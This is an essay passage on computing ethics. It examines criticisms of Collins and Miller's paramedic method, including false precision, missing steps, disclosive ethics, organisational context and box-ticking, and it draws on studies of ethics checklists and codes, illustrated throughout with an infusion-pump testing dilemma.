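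That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The study had no comparison group, the students were reporting on their own thinking, and the dilemma had no correct answer, so keeping the first choice was not a mistake. The finding is still a warning for the paramedic method, because a tester who has already decided to ship the pumps can fill in every row of the table in a way that supports that decision. Wiese and Magana's opening step would make this easier to catch. If students wrote down their first choice before listing any stakeholders, a teacher could count how many changed it and ask the rest which entry in the table would have changed their minds.

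## Objections to step-by-step ethics, and the replies

Few critics appear to have discussed the paramedic method by name. Gotterbarn did, and he had probably known about it since its publication, because his own paper, *The Use and Abuse of Computer Ethics* (1992), appeared in the same journal issue as Collins and Miller's. A user can partly answer his complaint about an option's unidentified elements by splitting a vague option into specific ones, such as a label on every pump and a note in the manual, though the method doesn't include this step.

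Most of the other criticism is about broader subjects, such as decision procedures in general, codes of ethics or checklists, and applies to the paramedic method to varying degrees.

### False precision

The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Computer Ethics and Moral Methodology*, rejects "quasi-algorithmic procedures of moral decision making". He thinks applied ethics still hasn't settled how to justify a moral judgment. If he is right, a series of steps can't supply that justification, and may hide the fact that it is missing. A manager who sees three options ranked in a neat table could easily mistake the ranking for a measurement, when the tester based it on her own sense of how much a broken promise matters.

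Van den Hoven's alternative is wide reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their moral beliefs until the beliefs support one another. He offers it as a way out of what he considers a false choice between judging each case on its own and applying universal principles. *Disrupting Assumptions About Technology and Ethics in Engineering and Computing Education* explains that the beliefs to be reconciled are considered judgments, moral principles and background theories, which include ethical theories and other relevant theories. The background theories stop people from simply choosing the principles that fit the judgments they already hold.

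Suppose a programmer sees nothing wrong with giving a friend a copy of a program, but also believes that nobody should take other people's property. Whether these beliefs conflict depends on what property is. If she thinks that people naturally own whatever they make, she has a reason to change her mind about the copy. If she thinks that societies create property because of its good results, she may instead narrow the principle so that it forbids copying only when copying would discourage people from writing programs. She then has to test the narrower principle on other cases, such as a company that copies a rival's program, and may need to revise it again.

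Defenders of step-by-step methods accept much of van den Hoven's criticism. Walter Maner, who surveyed such methods in 2002, thought that no general algorithm could guarantee sound ethical deliberation, but that heuristics could make it more dependable. Loui and Miller report that Maner's collection included the paramedic method, a method for business ethics and a procedure from the US Department of Defense. They deny that any of these works mechanically, but think such methods suit engineers' habit of solving problems and help engineers avoid specific traps in judgment. Miller is defending his own method here. He and Loui don't name the traps, but overlooking an affected group is surely one of them.

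So the objection counts mainly against people who read too much into the table. Reflective equilibrium also has no obvious stopping point, which is a problem when delivery is two days away. The tester could treat her ranking as a first judgment, act on it, and examine it more carefully before the next release. Van den Hoven wants to keep the ideal that moral decisions should be justified in public discussion, and a written table at least gives other people something to dispute.

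Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, also distrust heuristics. Maner used the word for a method that guides a decision without guaranteeing the answer, but they mean a mental shortcut that saves effort by ignoring part of the information. They argue that a shortcut that worked in earlier cases may fit a new one badly, and that moral shortcuts often depend on emotions such as indignation. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to someone who fills in the paramedic lists properly, because she is gathering information, but it does apply to a tester who copies the stakeholder list from last year's pump.

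### Missing steps

Maner mapped a representative set of procedures onto twelve common stages, identified faults they shared, and showed how to adapt the resulting model for general use and for computer ethics. Loui and Miller don't report how well the paramedic method did, but comparing it with other procedures in the same way exposes some gaps, at least in the version that the Therac-25 exercise uses.

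One objection is that Collins and Miller's method never requires users to clarify their concepts. In the procedure in *Reflections on Cyberethics Education for Millennial Software Engineers* (2017), by contrast, the user first checks whether a professional code can help with a moral issue. If the issue remains, she clarifies the concepts involved and puts the issue in context before applying any ethical theory, so she has a chance to clear up the kind of conceptual muddle that Moor described. In the infusion pump case, the manager might insist that the delayed rate change is a "known limitation" and not a fault. If the tester accepts this, she leaves her duty to report faults out of the drawing without having thought about it.

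The steps also run mostly in one direction. The two teachers use the ethical cycle, a procedure devised by van de Poel and Royakkers. Students state the moral problem, analyse it, look for options, evaluate them and reflect on the result together, and they often have to restate the problem after analysing it. Users of the Therac-25 version repeat only the last two phases. Someone who thinks of the nurses during the negotiation gets no instruction to go back and add them to the list.

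A deeper reason for the loop is that Van de Poel and Royakkers regard moral problems as "ill-structured", meaning there is no single right way to describe the problem and usually no complete list of options. They made the cycle resemble engineering design, where people expect to revise an early version. On this view, a user who fixes the facts first and then ranks the options has misunderstood the kind of problem she has.

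The paramedic method is closer to design than this objection suggests. Users already construct new alternatives and don't need to find the best possible one. One more instruction could have users return to the stakeholder list. Adding a step for every stage in Maner's model would be riskier, because a programmer with a deadline may skip a long procedure altogether.

### Starting with the technology

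The paramedic method starts with a dilemma that its user has already noticed. Brey (2000), in *Method in Computer Ethics*, thinks that much of computer ethics comes earlier. He argues that many systems have moral properties that stay hidden because the technology is too complex or too little known, and he calls the work of revealing them "disclosive computer ethics". A researcher takes a widely shared value, such as privacy, in its loose everyday sense and examines how a system supports or undermines it. She might find that search engines weaken people's control over information about themselves. She needs a precise theory of privacy only afterwards. Brey prefers this order partly because readers who reject a theory may also reject any finding that depends on it.

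Brey directs this argument at Moor, who in his view assumes that computer ethicists mostly solve problems people already recognise. He accepts that some cases need no disclosure. Everyone already knows that anonymous speech online raises moral questions, for example, so the task is to answer them. The tester's case is similar, because she has found the fault and knows it could hurt someone. She couldn't do a full disclosive study in two days, since Brey ideally wants computer scientists, social scientists and philosophers to do it together. But she could try a small version by going through the pump's features with privacy in mind. She might then ask who can read the log of which nurse silenced an alarm, an issue nobody had thought of as a dilemma.

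Huff (2019), in *For ethical reflection, establish a clear technical foundation*, worries about people who notice a moral problem and then only reflect on it. Huff, who also worked on the *Good Computing* drafts, introduced the term "ethical bypassing" for ethical analysis that doesn't lead to ethical action. He thinks courses built on ethical theory and its application may encourage this, because students can avoid technical decisions by reflecting at length. He recommends that ethicists and engineers start with the technical questions. The tester, for example, might spend an afternoon on the conflict between candour and safety when she should be finding out whether a small change could block rate adjustments during an alarm.

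This is a serious objection to a method that begins with people and their duties. The user can consider a technical fix when she constructs an alternative, but by then she may have used most of her time. Huff admits, though, that nobody has really tested whether it is better to begin with technical expertise. Doing so also has a danger, and the two teachers warn students against "nerding harder", or looking for a technical answer to a problem that needs a social, legal or political one. Even if the tester could block the adjustments, she would still have to decide whether to tell the hospital about the pumps it already has.

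### The organisation behind the choice

The same teachers want students to stop thinking of ethics as mainly about the "correctness" of individual choices. They point out that engineers usually work in groups, and that a company's culture gradually shapes what its employees think is right. New ethical problems often come from everyday habits that nobody sees as moral decisions. Courses that focus on disasters can make students feel the subject is irrelevant to them. One student said, "I'm never going to be designing something as consequential as an O-ring", referring to the kind of seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

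The paramedic method can be criticized for not leading its users to question the conditions that create a dilemma. The tester can list her company as a stakeholder and diagram its duties, but no step leads her to ask why the company finishes testing two days before delivery, or who benefits from that schedule. If the company always works this way, she will face a similar dilemma with the next product, however well she handles this one.

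Gogoll and colleagues accept that business models, politics and law cause many of the problems that people blame on software. But they argue that engineers still have choices within those limits, and they illustrate this with a robot that cares for elderly people. Society decides whether robots should do such work, a company decides whether to build one, and a project team decides what it should be able to do. The developers then decide how to build it. They can't decide whether an old person should live alone with a machine, but they can make its camera blur images or store none. If a developer realises that the people above her may have overlooked a major issue, she has a duty to check with them.

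Gogoll and colleagues want development teams to deliberate about ethics throughout a project, in three steps. The team first identifies the values at stake, using existing codes as a guide. It then examines these values by asking whether everyone would want a feature in all similar situations, whether its benefits outweigh its costs, and which attitudes it encourages. Finally, it looks for a solution that is technically possible. Gogoll and colleagues call ethical reflection "a skill rather than a checklist", but their proposal is also a step-by-step procedure. It differs from the paramedic method mainly in that a team uses it from the start of a project, not only when someone has a dilemma.

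Their argument for involving engineers is much like the original case for the paramedic method. An ethicist on every team would cost too much, and there may not be enough ethicists who understand software. Some decisions also reach engineers anyway. For example, when people asked Google to remove information about them from its search results, a software engineer in effect made the final decision on at least some requests by flagging them as a bug, with no final review by the legal team.

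Dividing the decisions by level would help the tester see that shipping the pumps isn't her choice alone, but it could also let each level assume that another has dealt with the problem. Developers can't fix that through deliberation without their managers' help. Gogoll (2022), in a summary also called *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, says that sustaining such deliberation requires attention to management structures.

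### Box-ticking

Another common criticism is that people complete an ethics form and stop thinking. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework that itself includes a checklist, reports two versions of it. The first is that the meaning of an ethical requirement depends on context, so no fixed set of questions can replace judgment. The second is that users may believe they have met the requirement once they have answered the questions.

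There is recent evidence that people do fill in such forms badly. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) covers 3,214 papers and their checklists from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. Everyone who submitted a paper had to complete a checklist on matters such as research ethics and possible effects on society. Nearly half the authors didn't adequately justify answering "no", and many filled in the form carelessly and made logical errors. The conference had accepted all 3,214 papers, including those with careless answers.

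Timing may be part of the explanation. Authors fill in the form when their research is largely finished, and Gogoll and colleagues warn that people who consider values only at the end tend to fit them to what they have already done. Someone using the paramedic method still has to decide what to do, so her answers can change what happens.

Giving people an ethical text before they decide may not help much either. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios, each with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. All the participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random (29 students and 49 professionals), read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's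 culture and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, developers could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at work. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to stay, as did 47 of the 56 who hadn't.

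A study with groups of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, so these results don't show that the code has none. In the scenario about the responsibility to report, 9 of 49 professionals with the code chose the second action, compared with 19 of 56 without it, and even that difference wasn't significant. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics. The participants who got the code weren't given a procedure for applying it, and Collins and Miller tried to provide such a procedure.

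News stories may have had more influence than the code. Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars cheated emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have built such software, and students who didn't mention it were more willing to. The students who mentioned it may also have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that memorable cases help.

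Checklists have saved lives in aviation, medicine and structural engineering, according to Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* project. But a developer can't tell just by looking that a product is fair, whereas a pilot can usually see whether an item on the list is done. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 of the kind of people who would use it, according to the abstract on the Inclusive Design Research Centre's website. The researchers concluded that a checklist could turn improvised practices into a regular process and give more power to individuals who already want to raise the issue, although an organisation's culture may affect how well it works.

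The same could be true of the paramedic method. If the pump manufacturer expected a stakeholder table before every release, the tester could produce one without looking like a troublemaker. But colleagues who didn't care would also have to produce one, and some would do it as carelessly as the conference authors did. A standard company form could also be too general. Madaio, Chen and colleagues note in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose resources may not be relevant or specific enough for a team to use.

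The paramedic method is harder than a checklist to complete without thinking, because the user has to supply the stakeholders, duties and alternatives herself and then choose, rather than report whether she has dealt with items someone else wrote in advance. Even so, she could write entries such as "patients: safe treatment" and "hospital: good value", which would fit almost any medical product. The conference authors also had to explain themselves in their own words, and many did it badly.

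In *Ethically Aligned Design*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) tested a method more like Collins and Miller's. It was RESOLVEDD, a nine-step strategy from business ethics for people with no background in philosophy. They required five teams of four or five students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland to use it while designing a futuristic product. The teams disliked it, cared more about whether their products would be useful and viable, and doubted that the documents they had to write would help. But the documents recorded their decisions and reasons, and having to use the method made them think about their own responsibility.

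Vakkuri and colleagues expect developers to abandon such a method once nobody requires it. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group and report no follow-up after the course. The teams adapted the method by relying on group discussion, which seemed to work well. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* also recommends group discussion as a remedy for box-ticking. Participants debate the checklist together, and nobody expects them to find every issue.

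The written record did not make anyone accountable. The teams argued that they were only making concepts and prototypes, or passed responsibility to the end user. A paramedic table could fail in the same way, because the hospital might later learn from it what the company knew but not who had agreed to act. The diagram of duties could help if the team wrote a person's name at the start of each arrow, rather than just "the manufacturer".
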